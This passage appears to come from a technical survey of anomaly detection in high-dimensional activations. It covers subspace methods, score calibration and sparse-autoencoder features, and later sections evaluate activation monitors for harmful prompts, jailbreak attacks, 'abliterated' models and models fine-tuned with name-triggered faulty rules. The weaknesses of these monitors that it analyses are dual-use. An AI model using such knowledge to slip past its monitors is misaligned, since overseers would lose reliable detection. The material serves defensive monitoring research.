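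The problem is worse for pairs of features. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.8 and a new input has the values (1.5, −1.5), in standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance for this pair is 22.5, and a normal input scores at least that high on a given pair like this about once in 77,000 times. That would be strong evidence if the builder had chosen the pair in advance, but a normal input has 8.4 million pairs, and on average 109 of them are at least this extreme.

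Zimek and colleagues recommend choosing a few candidate subspaces without looking at the input. Alternatively, the builder can run the same search on held-out normal inputs and compare the new input's largest score with their largest scores. This restores the false positive rate but requires a high cutoff. To keep the rate below 5% over all pairs, a Bonferroni correction sets the cutoff at a squared distance of about 38. The last section's example with a correlation of 0.95, which scored 90, would still exceed this cutoff, but the one with 0.8 would not.

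### Random subsets of features

Lazarevic and Kumar proposed the simplest subspace method in *Feature bagging for outlier detection* (2005). It runs a base detector for a chosen number of rounds, each on a random subset of the $d$ features. According to *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter on subspace methods, each round draws a random number $r$ between $d/2$ and $d-1$, then picks $r$ features at random. Lazarevic and Kumar used the local outlier factor as the base detector. An input's final score is the sum of its scores from all rounds. Another version combines ranks instead, listing the top-ranked input from every round, then the second-ranked input from every round, and so on.

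Each round uses three quarters of the features on average, so 40 rounds take about as much computation as 30 runs on the full vectors. The chapter reports consistent improvements over full-dimensional detectors on many real data sets, but there is little reason to expect the method to help much with a sparse anomaly in 4,096 activations. Suppose the base detector is the sum of squares and an anomaly adds 5 standard deviations to one feature. In a round that uses 3,072 features, including the shifted one, the score rises by 0.32 of its own standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for the full sum.

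Averaging removes even this small gain. Over many rounds, every feature is used equally often, so the average approaches a fixed multiple of the full sum of squares. Any improvement must come from a base detector that does more than add up features, such as the local outlier factor.

A later variant, rotated bagging, uses random directions instead of random features. For 4,096-dimensional data, it projects onto 34 directions in each round. Using random directions makes sense for activations because concepts may not line up with coordinates. However, a random 34-dimensional subspace captures on average less than 1% of a shift's squared length.

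### Subspaces chosen from the data

The subspace outlier degree (SOD) chooses a different subspace for each input. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2009), in *Outlier Detection in Axis-Parallel Subspaces of High Dimensional Data*, compare a point $p$ with a small reference set of similar points. To build it, they find the $k$ nearest neighbours of every point and take the $l$ points that share the most neighbours with $p$. They then select the features on which the reference set varies least:

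$$Q=\left\{j:\ \operatorname{var}_j<\alpha\,\overline{\operatorname{var}}\right\},\qquad \text{SOD}(p)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in Q}(p_j-\mu_j)^2}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\operatorname{var}_j$ are the mean and variance of feature $j$ in the reference set, and $\overline{\operatorname{var}}$ is the average variance over all features. Kriegel and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.8$. A point scores highly if it deviates from its neighbours in features where they have similar values, and the set $Q$ shows which features were responsible. For $n$ points, the computation grows as $d\,n^2$, mostly because of the neighbour search.

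The researchers simulated 430 normal points and 20 outliers that differed from them on three features, then added up to 97 irrelevant features. With 100 features, SOD's 17 highest-ranked points were all true outliers, while the local outlier factor got much worse as the number of irrelevant features grew. The only real data were 15 career statistics for basketball players, on which the researchers found no clear advantage for SOD over a detector based on angles. SOD's top outlier there was a player who had attempted only two three-point shots in his career and made both.

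SOD searches for neighbours before selecting the relevant features, so irrelevant features can distort the search. It also relies on a single subspace, so a wrong choice of features can't be corrected later. According to the textbook chapter, the variance of individual features contains no information about broken relations between them, and methods that combine many subspaces almost always do better.

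On raw activations from the first token of LLaMA2-7B, SOD would also select all but two of the 4,096 coordinates. Those two have massive activations and vary so much that they alone raise the average variance to nearly 7, so the other 4,094 would all count as low-variance. To avoid this, the builder would have to rescale the coordinates first.

In *HiCS* (short for high-contrast subspaces), Keller, Müller and Böhm first search for features that depend on each other, then score the inputs. The textbook chapter explains the idea with the example of a 20-year-old who has Alzheimer's disease. Many people in a data set may be 20, and many may have the disease, but hardly anyone is in both groups. Such a combination can only be surprising if the features are related.

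The contrast measure compares observed counts with the counts expected under independence. Suppose there are 10,000 reference vectors and the test region should contain 10% of them. For a pair of features, the program picks a random range on each that holds about 3,162 vectors. If the features were independent, about 1,000 vectors would fall in both ranges. The program measures the departure from this count with a statistical test and averages the result over many random ranges.

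The HiCS search starts with pairs of features and extends only the high-contrast pairs to triples, then to larger subspaces. It drops a subspace if adding one feature gives higher contrast. HiCS then runs the local outlier factor in each remaining subspace and averages the scores. According to the chapter, this did better than feature bagging in the original experiments.

With 4,096 features, HiCS would need about 420 million tests to check every pair on 50 random ranges, before it reached any triples. Activations are also so widely correlated that a great many pairs might pass. The search can miss relations that appear only among three or more features. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 at random and a third is always their product. Any two of the three look independent, so HiCS would have no basis for extending a pair to the triple and would not flag an input that broke the rule. However,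 HiCS chooses its subspaces without using the input, so it avoids the bias of picking the most extreme subspace afterwards.

### Random cuts and random projections

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an input from the reference data. To build each tree, the program takes a random sample of typically 256 vectors. It picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum in the sample, then splits the sample at that value. It repeats this within each part until every vector is alone. A new input follows the same cuts down the tree, and its outlier score is based on the number of cuts it passes, averaged over many trees. Ordinary inputs need about eight cuts, while an outlier may need only three or four. Scoring takes very little compute, and with samples of fixed size, the amount doesn't grow with the reference data.

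Isolation forest had the best average rank in the earlier comparison on tabular data, but it is poorly suited to finding sparse anomalies among thousands of features. With 100 trees and eight cuts in each, an input passes about 800 cuts, and the chance that any of them uses a given feature out of 4,096 is only 18%. The original method can first discard features with low kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the z-scores and is high for features with occasional extreme values. In language models, this would favour the coordinates with massive activations. If one token in 500 has a massive value in some coordinate, that coordinate's kurtosis is about 500, compared with 3 for a Gaussian feature.

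Fitting to clean reference data creates another weakness, because every cut lies within the range of the sampled values. If a feature is outside that range at 5 standard deviations, it follows the same path at 50. In their comparison on tabular data, Han and colleagues fitted the detectors to data that included anomalies, so some cuts could fall between the anomalies and the normal points.

LODA, the lightweight on-line detector of anomalies, which Tomáš Pevný published in 2016, combines histograms of random projections. Each projection gives random Gaussian weights to $\sqrt d$ randomly chosen features and zero weight to the rest. The program projects the reference data onto each of $T$ such vectors $w_t$ and builds a histogram $\hat p_t$ of the results. The score of a new input is

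$$S(x)=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \hat p_t\!\left(w_t^\top x\right).$$

With 4,096 features, each LODA projection uses 64 of them, so 100 projections need 6,400 multiplications per input, compared with about 17 million for a full Mahalanobis distance. LODA can also update its histograms as new data arrive. Unlike HBOS, it can detect some inputs that break the usual relations between features, because a projection may happen to combine related features with opposite signs.

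Sparse anomalies are again hard to detect, because a given feature appears in only one or two of the 100 projections on average, and about a fifth of the features appear in none. When a feature appears, 63 others add noise to the same projection. For independent Gaussian features, a shift of 5 in one feature raises the LODA score by only about 0.04 of the score's standard deviation.

### Putting scores on a common scale

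Scores from subspaces of different sizes are not directly comparable, because distances grow with the number of features. About 16% of normal inputs exceed a squared distance of 60 over 50 independent Gaussian features, but only about one in three million exceeds a squared distance of 30 over two features. A detector that adds the raw distances or takes the largest would give more weight to the 50-feature distance, even though it is far less unusual.

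Dividing by the number of features corrects only the average score. With two features, 14% of normal inputs score above 2 per feature, compared with about one in 27,000 with 50 features. SOD's formula has a related problem because it divides a distance that grows as $\sqrt{|Q|}$ by $|Q|$. A point one unit from the mean on each selected feature scores 0.5 with four features but 0.1 with 100. Zimek and colleagues call this normalisation too simplistic. They also criticise HiCS for averaging scores from subspaces of different sizes without rescaling, though this did little harm in the original experiments, where the relevant subspaces had only two to five features.

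The same problem arises when a detector combines different methods. The FeatureBagging class in ELKI, a data-mining library, allows only one base algorithm at a time because the score ranges of different algorithms are incompatible, according to its documentation page, *Class FeatureBagging*. The safest solution is to calculate each subspace's score on held-out normal inputs and use those scores to convert new ones to empirical p-values. As with single features, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of held-out inputs, so in a search over millions of subspaces the p-values soon become too coarse to separate the most unusual ones.

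### When averaging hides the signal

Once the scores are comparable, the detector has to combine them. In the earlier example of 4,096 independent Gaussian features, the detector can divide the features into equal blocks and score each block by its sum of squares. It flags an input if the largest block score exceeds a cutoff set for a 5% false positive rate. The table shows the share of anomalies it catches.

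| Features per block | 1 feature shifted by 5 | All features shifted by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 63% | 11% |
| 64 | 18% | 26% |
| 4,096 | 9% | 99% |

Averaging the block scores gives the results in the last row for any block size, because the average is the full sum divided by the number of blocks. A block of 64 features that contains the shifted feature scores 2.2 standard deviations above normal, but its average with 63 ordinary blocks is only 0.28 standard deviations above normal. Whether to use the average or the largest score therefore depends on how widely the evidence is spread, as it did for single features.

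Small blocks offer no advantage over single features here because the features are independent. Subspaces are meant to detect broken relations between features, which a block can do only if it contains the related features. Grouping correlated features would therefore be more useful than forming blocks at random.

Some methods ignore the subspaces in which an input looks ordinary, so that these don't dilute the signal from the others. One called OUTRES counts a subspace only if the density of points around the input is at least two standard deviations below the local average, then multiplies the scores of the subspaces it counts. But among 1,000 independent subspaces with Gaussian densities, about 23 would pass this test by chance, so the final score still needs calibration on normal inputs.

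According to the textbook chapter, neither full-dimensional nor subspace methods solve the case where many features are slightly informative and even more are irrelevant. For example, if 400 of 4,096 independent features shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the full sum catches about 11% of the anomalies and the largest single feature catches 5.5%, at a false positive rate of 5%. A probe trained on labelled examples would catch nearly all of them, because the shift along the right direction is six standard deviations. A concept spread over hundreds of coordinates in a language model may produce this kind of anomaly.

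### Training the network to use fewer features

The methods so far take the features as given. Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024), in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, change the network instead. In an ordinary image classifier, the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum over all entries of the last activation vector $h(x)$. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, keeps only the $s$ largest terms of that sum:

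$$f_c(x)=\sum_{j\in \text{top } s} w_{cj}\,h_j(x).$$

The selected features can differ between classes and between images. Training with this rule encourages the network to base each decision on a few strong features. After training, Ghosal and colleagues score inputs by the nearest-neighbour distance described earlier.

On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, the average FPR95 was 31.25%, down from 47.21% for nearest neighbours on an ordinary network. This is a drop of 15.96 percentage points, or about a third of the original rate, though Ghosal and colleagues describe it as a reduction of 15.96%. Most of the six sets of anomalies were very unlike the reference images. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 75.14% to 75.59%.

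The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. FPR95 fell from 18.50% to 14.99% on anomalies very different from the reference data, and from 58.34% to 50.10% on similar ones. A simple score computed from the classifier's outputs reached 50.64% on the similar anomalies.

Despite the name, the test-time distance uses the whole activation vector. Because training changes the vectors to make this full-dimensional distance work better, the result doesn't show that scoring small subspaces of an ordinary network would help as much. Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on the error of a density estimate based on the $k$-th neighbour among $N$ reference vectors in $m$ dimensions. One term of the bound scales as $(k/N)^{1/m}$. With $k=10$ and $N=50{,}000$, this term is 0.996 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.958 for 200, so removing 90% of the dimensions hardly changes it. The term falls substantially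 only at a few dozen dimensions or fewer. The bound therefore explains the improvement only if training makes the features effectively very low-dimensional.

Retraining is practical for a DenseNet on 50,000 small images, but much less so for a large language model. It requires the training data and enough computing power to repeat at least part of the training. Many people who monitor a model have neither, and some can't change its weights at all. The retrained model might also behave differently from the one they wanted to monitor. The method also relies on a fixed list of classes. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is the vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries, and selecting the top terms separately for each entry would make the last layer much slower.

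### Splitting activations by the classifier's weights

A trained network's weights also define subspaces, which can be used without retraining. Uematsu, Haruki and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-induced information loss of outliers in deep neural networks*, found that the later layers of image classifiers act mainly along a small number of directions. Activations from normal images line up with these directions, so most of their information passes through, but much of the information in OOD images is lost. The shapes of digits, for instance, are of little use for classifying animals and vehicles. Uematsu and colleagues therefore score an input by how much of its activation vector lies along the directions that the next layer's weights use. They found a sharp change at one layer in each network, as long as the number of classes was fairly small.

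*Activation Subspaces* applies this idea to the last layer and uses both parts of the vector. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the final weight matrix $W$ turns 2,048 activations into 1,000 class scores. At least 1,048 directions therefore have no effect on the output. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend this set to directions with only a small effect. They find them with a singular value decomposition,

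$$W=U\Lambda V^\top,$$

which gives perpendicular directions (the columns of $V$) in order of their influence on the class scores. The first $k$ directions form the decisive subspace and the rest form the insignificant subspace. They choose $k$ so that the two parts of a normal activation vector have about the same average length, which avoids tuning it on anomalies.

Zöngür and colleagues argue that the two parts are useful for detecting different anomalies. Training pushes every activation, including those of unfamiliar images, towards the directions that represent known classes. It has little effect on the insignificant directions, which may therefore retain more general information about the image. The score for the insignificant directions is the average cosine similarity to the most similar vectors in a random 10% of the training set. It works best for anomalies very different from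 the reference data.

To detect anomalies that resemble the reference data, one method uses the part of the activations that affects the network's answer. Several existing detectors prune or rescale the largest activations before computing a score from the outputs. Directions that don't affect the answer can still change which activations are largest, so removing those directions first makes these detectors more consistent.

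The final score is a product, with an exponent that sets the balance between the two parts:

$$S=S_{\text{insignificant}}^{\lambda}\cdot S_{\text{decisive}} .$$

Here a higher $S$ means a more normal input. Combining the parts required rescaling, as discussed above, because cosine similarities fall in a narrow range. Zöngür and colleagues replace an average similarity $c$ with $-\log(1-c)$, which turns 0.90 and 0.99 into 2.3 and 4.6. They choose $\lambda$ on validation data. The combined method had lower false positive rates than established detectors, both on anomalies that resemble normal inputs and on very different ones.

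Kamoi and Kobayashi had already found that the Mahalanobis distance relies on information the classifier doesn't use, but they identified that information by its low variance. A direction the classifier doesn't use can also have high variance. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so the direction in activation space that does this has no effect on the answer. Zöngür and colleagues found that in the ResNet-50, this direction overlapped most with the highest-variance principal component, so a method that kept only low-variance directions would largely discard it.

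The method is harder to apply to a language model. A vector with 4,096 entries feeds an output matrix with tens of thousands of rows, one for each vocabulary item, so every direction may affect the output at least slightly. Some directions would still have only a weak effect, but middle layers have no single output matrix to define them, because many later layers read from the same residual stream.

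### One angle in the residual stream

LatentBiopsy reduces a language model's activation vector to one number. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, fits it on 200 harmless prompts. For each prompt, the method takes the residual-stream vector $f(x)$ at the last token of one layer. It then finds the first principal component $c$ of these vectors, the direction in which they vary most, and measures the angle

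$$\theta(x)=\arccos\frac{f(x)\cdot c}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

The score is the negative log-likelihood of $\theta$ under a Gaussian fitted to the harmless prompts, so it ranks inputs by the squared z-score of the angle and flags angles that are too small or too large. Scoring took less than half a millisecond per prompt.

Llorente-Saguer tested base, instruction-tuned and "abliterated" versions of two small model families, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The abliterated versions had their weights edited so that they could no longer refuse requests. The anomalies were 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the AUROC against 520 new harmless prompts was between 0.937 and 0.964. Removing the ability to refuse changed the AUROC by at most 0.005, so the signal doesn't depend on the mechanism that produces refusals.

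The false positive rate is less impressive. At the threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts, the reported precision is between 87.5% and 92.8%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, this means the detector also flags 7% to 13% of the harmless ones. A slightly stricter threshold could take the detector from catching almost all harmful prompts to catching almost none, because their angles are nearly the same, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians compared with 0.27 for harmless prompts.

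This narrow spread could also reflect a style that AdvBench requests share, such as short commands with similar wording, rather than their harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer included 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from a collection called XSTest, and the score separated them perfectly from the harmful ones. But XSTest has its own style, so the score could have separated the prompts by style. Harmless requests written in the style of AdvBench would be a better test.

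Llorente-Saguer also reports that harmful prompts are arranged in opposite ways in the two families, but this difference may come only from the arbitrary sign of a principal component, which does not affect the outlier score. In Qwen3.5, the average angle is about 1.80 radians for harmful prompts and 1.17 for harmless ones. In Qwen2.5, the averages are about 1.34 and 1.82. Reversing the component's sign changes $\theta$ to $\pi-\theta$. For Qwen3.5, this gives 1.34 for harmful prompts and 1.97 for harmless ones, almost the same as in Qwen2.5.

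Using one principal component worked better than using two, three or four at every layer of every model. This supports using a very small subspace, but the comparison doesn't include a Mahalanobis distance over all dimensions. With only 200 prompts for about 1,000 activations, that distance would need shrinkage or more reference data. In two of the six models, the Euclidean distance from the mean and the cosine similarity to it performed nearly as well as the single angle. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the harmful test prompts, which a real user could not do, though every layer had an AUROC above 0.88.

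## Using sparse autoencoder features as the coordinates

Because of superposition, one unusual concept may slightly change thousands of coordinates in a language model's activation vector, so a detector that looks for extreme coordinates can miss it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns new coordinates, called features, for the activation vectors of a larger one. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, so an unusual concept would change only a few of them. Two groups have compared outlier scores on SAE features with scores on raw language model activations, and the features have so far brought little or no improvement.

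### How an SAE rewrites an activation vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder uses $z$ to build an approximation $\hat a$ of the original:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_E\,a+b_E),\qquad \hat a=W_D\,z+b_D .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and each column of $W_D$ is that feature's direction in activation space. The decoder therefore describes the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Training leaves the language model unchanged and minimises

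$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

on average over many activation vectors. The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises active features, so most entries of $z$ end up at zero for any given input. A top-$k$ SAE enforces this directly by keeping the $k$ largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 features on models whose activation vectors have 1,536 to 4,096 entries. In LLaMA3-8B, an input activated 66 of these features on average. Researchers usually interpret a feature by finding the inputs that activate it most strongly (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026).

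The pentagon from the discussion of superposition, in which five concepts share two dimensions, shows how an SAE can separate overlapping concepts. Suppose each row of $W_E$ points along one concept's direction and every bias is −0.31. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the input's dot products with the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After the bias and the ReLU, the first feature is 0.69 and the other four are zero. The decoder multiplies the first direction by 1.45 × 0.69, which is about 1, and so restores the original vector.

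SAE features also avoid the problem of arbitrary axes. If we rotate every activation vector, we can rotate the SAE's weights to match, and the feature values and training loss stay the same. Unlike principal components, the feature directions don't have to be perpendicular, so an SAE can have more features than the activation space has dimensions.

These advantages depend on what the SAE has learned. If an anomaly lies along a direction missing from the dictionary, it may barely change the features and appear only in the reconstruction error $a-\hat a$. An SAE trained only on reference data gets no training signal to learn a feature for a concept that never occurs there. Even if a feature has a convincing description, the network may not use it in its computation.

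### Scoring features that are usually zero

Z-scores behave strangely on SAE features because most features are zero on most inputs. Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of the reference inputs and always has the value 1 when active. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so whenever it is active its squared z-score is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If each SAE feature is treated as either on or off, an active feature adds 1 to the squared diagonal Mahalanobis distance if it is active on half the inputs, and 999 if it is active on one input in 1,000. The distance therefore depends mostly on how rare the active features are.

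If a feature was never active in the reference data, its variance there is zero, so its z-score is undefined. A simple alternative is to count how many such features a new input activates. Normal inputs will activate some too, because a feature active on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 reference inputs.

Both scores ignore relations between features, which can still matter after an SAE has rewritten the activations. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested this on Gemma 2, using only the ten strongest features in each layer. They recorded every feature that appeared in the reference texts and scored new texts by how many of their features had been recorded. This method detected off-topic texts with an average AUROC of 0.845. Recording pairs of features from adjacent layers instead raised the average to 0.916,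 and triples gave 0.913. Some off-topic texts evidently combined recorded features in ways that the reference texts did not.

### Detecting a faulty rule in Llama

Johnston and colleagues compared SAE features with raw activations on the fine-tuned models described earlier, which follow a faulty rule when a prompt contains certain names. They fitted each detector on the easiest quarter of the questions with trusted names and tested it on the hardest quarter, using names and questions that were not in the reference data. Their top-$k$ SAEs came from the original Llama 3.1 8B, before it was fine-tuned to follow the faulty rules.

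The table gives the mean AUROC on Llama after combining the layers, with separate averages for arithmetic and for the other tasks.

| Features and score | All ten tasks | Five arithmetic tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 |
| Raw activations, full Mahalanobis | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 |
| SAE, count of never-seen features | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 |
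| SAE, diagonal Mahalanobis | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 |

On arithmetic, the full Mahalanobis distance was already almost perfect, so the SAE could add very little. On the other tasks, every method was close to chance. The small differences between the overall averages in the first column are therefore weak evidence about which coordinates are better.

SAE features did better than raw activations in single layers. On the arithmetic tasks, the average AUROC before combining layers was 0.994 for the diagonal distance on SAE features and 0.913 for the full distance on raw activations. But Johnston and colleagues had SAEs for only some of the layers, and anomalies may have been easier to detect in those layers.

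Johnston and colleagues also found that the AUROCs of the full Mahalanobis distance and the count of never-seen features had a correlation of 0.99 across combinations of task and layer. The two methods therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. They could still disagree about individual inputs, because two detectors with the same AUROC can miss different anomalies.

The division between tasks also makes a high correlation almost inevitable. The correlation between these two methods is 0.99 across the ten AUROCs averaged in the table, but only about 0.5 across the five tasks outside arithmetic. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. Testing that would require comparing the detectors' scores on each input.

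In three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two sets of names on the test questions, so there was little to detect. This explains part of the gap between arithmetic and the other tasks. Llama had learned to behave differently in the remaining two, on city populations and text sentiment, but the AUROCs were still between 0.43 and 0.58.

The distance between the two kinds of prompt in activation space better explains how well the detectors did. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the mean normal and mean anomalous activations by the total variance. Detectors never did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and they rarely did badly when it was above 0.1. EleutherAI also found that the distance between the means explained performance well, and that this distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. If the faulty rule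 barely moves the activations, changing the coordinates may not help much.

The diagonal distance on SAE features came within 0.012 of the full distance on raw activations, even though it ignores all correlations. The SAE may have made the correlations unnecessary, or they may never have mattered for these tasks. A diagonal distance on the raw activations would help distinguish these explanations, but Johnston and colleagues did not report one. Their SAEs may also have lacked features for whatever fine-tuning added to the model.

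### Clusters, a mask and a sum

Chen and colleagues tried to detect unsafe responses using only safe ones as reference data. From one layer of each model, they recorded the activation vector at the last token of the model's own response. The reference data came from about 206,000 safe examples per model, including answers to mathematics and coding questions, harmless parts of the safety benchmarks, and refusals of attacks. The anomalies were harmful content, hateful language, and attacks generated by eight algorithms.

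Their simpler method, FreqMask-KM, has three steps:

1. Divide the SAE vectors of the safe data into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest cluster mean.
2. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe data, and keep only the most frequent ones. This set $M$, the mask, contains between 25 and 400 features, depending on the model.
3. Assign a new input to the cluster with the nearest mean $\mu_c$, using all the features, then add up its deviations from that mean over the features in the mask:

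$$S(x)=\sum_{j\in M}|z_j-\mu_{c,j}| .$$

This sums per-feature scores without dividing each deviation by the feature's usual spread, so features with large activations have the most influence.

The other method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a mask for each cluster that selects a few features from which the SAE can rebuild the cluster's activation vectors. On some models it also slightly adjusts the SAE's weights for each cluster. The outlier score is the size of the error $a-\hat a$ when the SAE uses only the features in the mask. This is a single score for the whole vector, so the method's success would not be evidence for scoring features one at a time.

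Chen and colleagues compared both methods with the full Mahalanobis distance and a Gaussian mixture, each on raw activations. The table shows AUROCs for the five larger models, and the last row gives the average share of anomalies caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.881 |
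| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.843 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.861 |
| Average AUROC | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| Caught at 5% false positives | 47% | 62% | 48% | 61% |

The averages are within 0.016 of each other, and no method is best on every model. At a 5% false positive rate, FreqMask-KM caught no more anomalies than the Mahalanobis distance. On a sixth, smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, all four methods had AUROCs below 0.80. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples averaged 0.986 on the five larger models and caught 94% of the anomalies.

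The Gaussian mixture is the most informative comparison. Chen and colleagues gave each of its 10 to 100 components a diagonal covariance, so it treats the raw coordinates as independent within each component. It still matched the two SAE methods. Describing the reference data as several clusters may therefore matter more than the choice of coordinates, although differences between the clusters' means can also capture some of the correlation between coordinates.

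All these results may be optimistic, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC and don't describe using a separate set of anomalies to do it. The choice of settings can matter far more than the choice of method. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM reached 0.914 with 50 clusters, but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. Someone with only safe data couldn't tell that 50 would work best.

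Detection also depends on the layer. On LLaMA3, the AUROC for detecting attacks was 0.956 at layer 25 and 0.799 at layer 24. Each layer had a new SAE, but the number of clusters and the mask size were the same. Chen and colleagues say they did not use AUROC to choose the layers in their main results. But they had chosen the other settings for layer 25, which may explain some of the difference.

### What the mask contributes

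To see whether the mask was necessary, Chen and colleagues scored all 16,384 features and chose the best number of clusters for that version.

| AUROC | Ministral | LLaMA3 | Qwen3 | GPT-oss | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.904 | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.781 | 0.766 |
| With a mask | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.915 | 0.900 | 0.856 |

The mask helped greatly on GPT-oss and Gemma and made almost no difference on the other three models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to size, since larger models may pack more concepts into each vector. But only two of the models were larger, and they come from different families, so other explanations are just as possible.

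On LLaMA3 and Qwen3, any mask of 400 to 1,600 features gave the same AUROC, so the features beyond the first 400 must have added very little to the score. Detection worked best with a mask of 50 features on GPT-oss and 25 on Gemma. The less frequent features apparently added noise that hid the signal on these two models, as irrelevant dimensions do in a full-dimensional distance.

Chen and colleagues construct an artificial example of this effect. One feature separates safe from unsafe inputs perfectly, and a growing number of rarely active features carry no information. With a mask that keeps only the most frequently active feature, the AUROC is 1. Without a mask, it approaches 0.5 as more uninformative features are added. But the same mask would remove the useful feature if it were rarely active. Shaheen and Mendelson instead discard the most frequently active features, because these provide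 little information about a text's topic.

Chen and colleagues base their approach on local sparsity, the idea that similar inputs activate a small, shared set of features. This suggests giving each cluster a mask of the features most often active in it. These masks averaged 0.790, compared with 0.904 for one mask shared by all clusters. The learned masks, which were also specific to each cluster, did much better, but they used a different score.

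One possible reason is that a cluster's own mask removes the features that would expose an anomaly. Suppose a feature is common in the data as a whole but almost always zero in one cluster. If a new input in that cluster activates the feature, the shared mask includes the deviation, but the cluster's own mask removes it. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

To test whether correlations between the masked features help, Chen and colleagues replaced the sum with a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster. The AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.848 on LLaMA3 and from 0.915 to 0.770 on Qwen3. It rose slightly on GPT-oss and Gemma when both scores used the same range of settings. They suggest that most clusters had too few examples to estimate the covariance reliably. Treating the features as independent was often better here, but this may be due to a lack of data rather than a lack of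 useful correlations.

In another test, they replaced raw activations with SAE features in CVDD, a weaker detector that measures the distance to the nearest of several learned centres. Its average AUROC rose from 0.692 to 0.806. They take this as evidence that the SAE space accounts for much of their methods' success, but the Mahalanobis distance and the Gaussian mixture reached about 0.9 without SAE features.

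### Familiar features at unusual strengths

Chen and colleagues found that safe and unsafe inputs mostly activated the same SAE features. For each cluster, they listed the masked features active in more than half of the safe inputs and those active in more than half of the unsafe inputs, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median ratio was at least 0.94 in every model. The score therefore had to rely on how strongly the inputs activated these features, although SAEs seem well suited to anomaly detection because an unusual input might activate an unusual feature.

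Rare features may still be useful. The mask had already removed the least frequent ones, and the lists left out any feature active in less than half of a group, so a feature that appears in one attack out of ten would not be on either list.

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a top-$k$ SAE on a vision transformer and identified the core features of each class, meaning those with the highest average activations. Unfamiliar images activated the core features of the class the network predicted, but more weakly than normal images did. Oh and colleagues score an image by the proportions between these features. If $P_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total core activation and $Q_i$ is its usual share for the class, the score is

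$$\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Because it divides by the total, the score would miss an image that activated all the core features equally weakly. The score's average AUROC was 87.26%, almost the same as the Mahalanobis distance (87.18%) and slightly below the relative Mahalanobis distance (87.60%). Its FPR95 was 40.96%, lower than their 44.43% and 43.40%. On a Swin Transformer, both Mahalanobis distances did better on both measures.

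*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its method measures the cosine similarity between an image's SAE features and the average features of its predicted class, then averages the result over several layers. On a vision transformer, the mean AUROC over eight sets of anomalies was 92.4%, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. On a ResNet-50, it was 89.6%, compared with 89.3% for the best alternative.

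Most of the gain on the vision transformer came from images very unlike the reference photographs, such as handwritten digits, clothing and medical scans. On NINCO, the set of similar photographs described earlier, the SAE score reached 87.3% and the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 87.2%. Part of the gain came from using several layers. Adding layers helped a nearest-neighbour detector on raw activations even more, but that detector still did worse than the SAE score.

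### New topics and a small labelled sample

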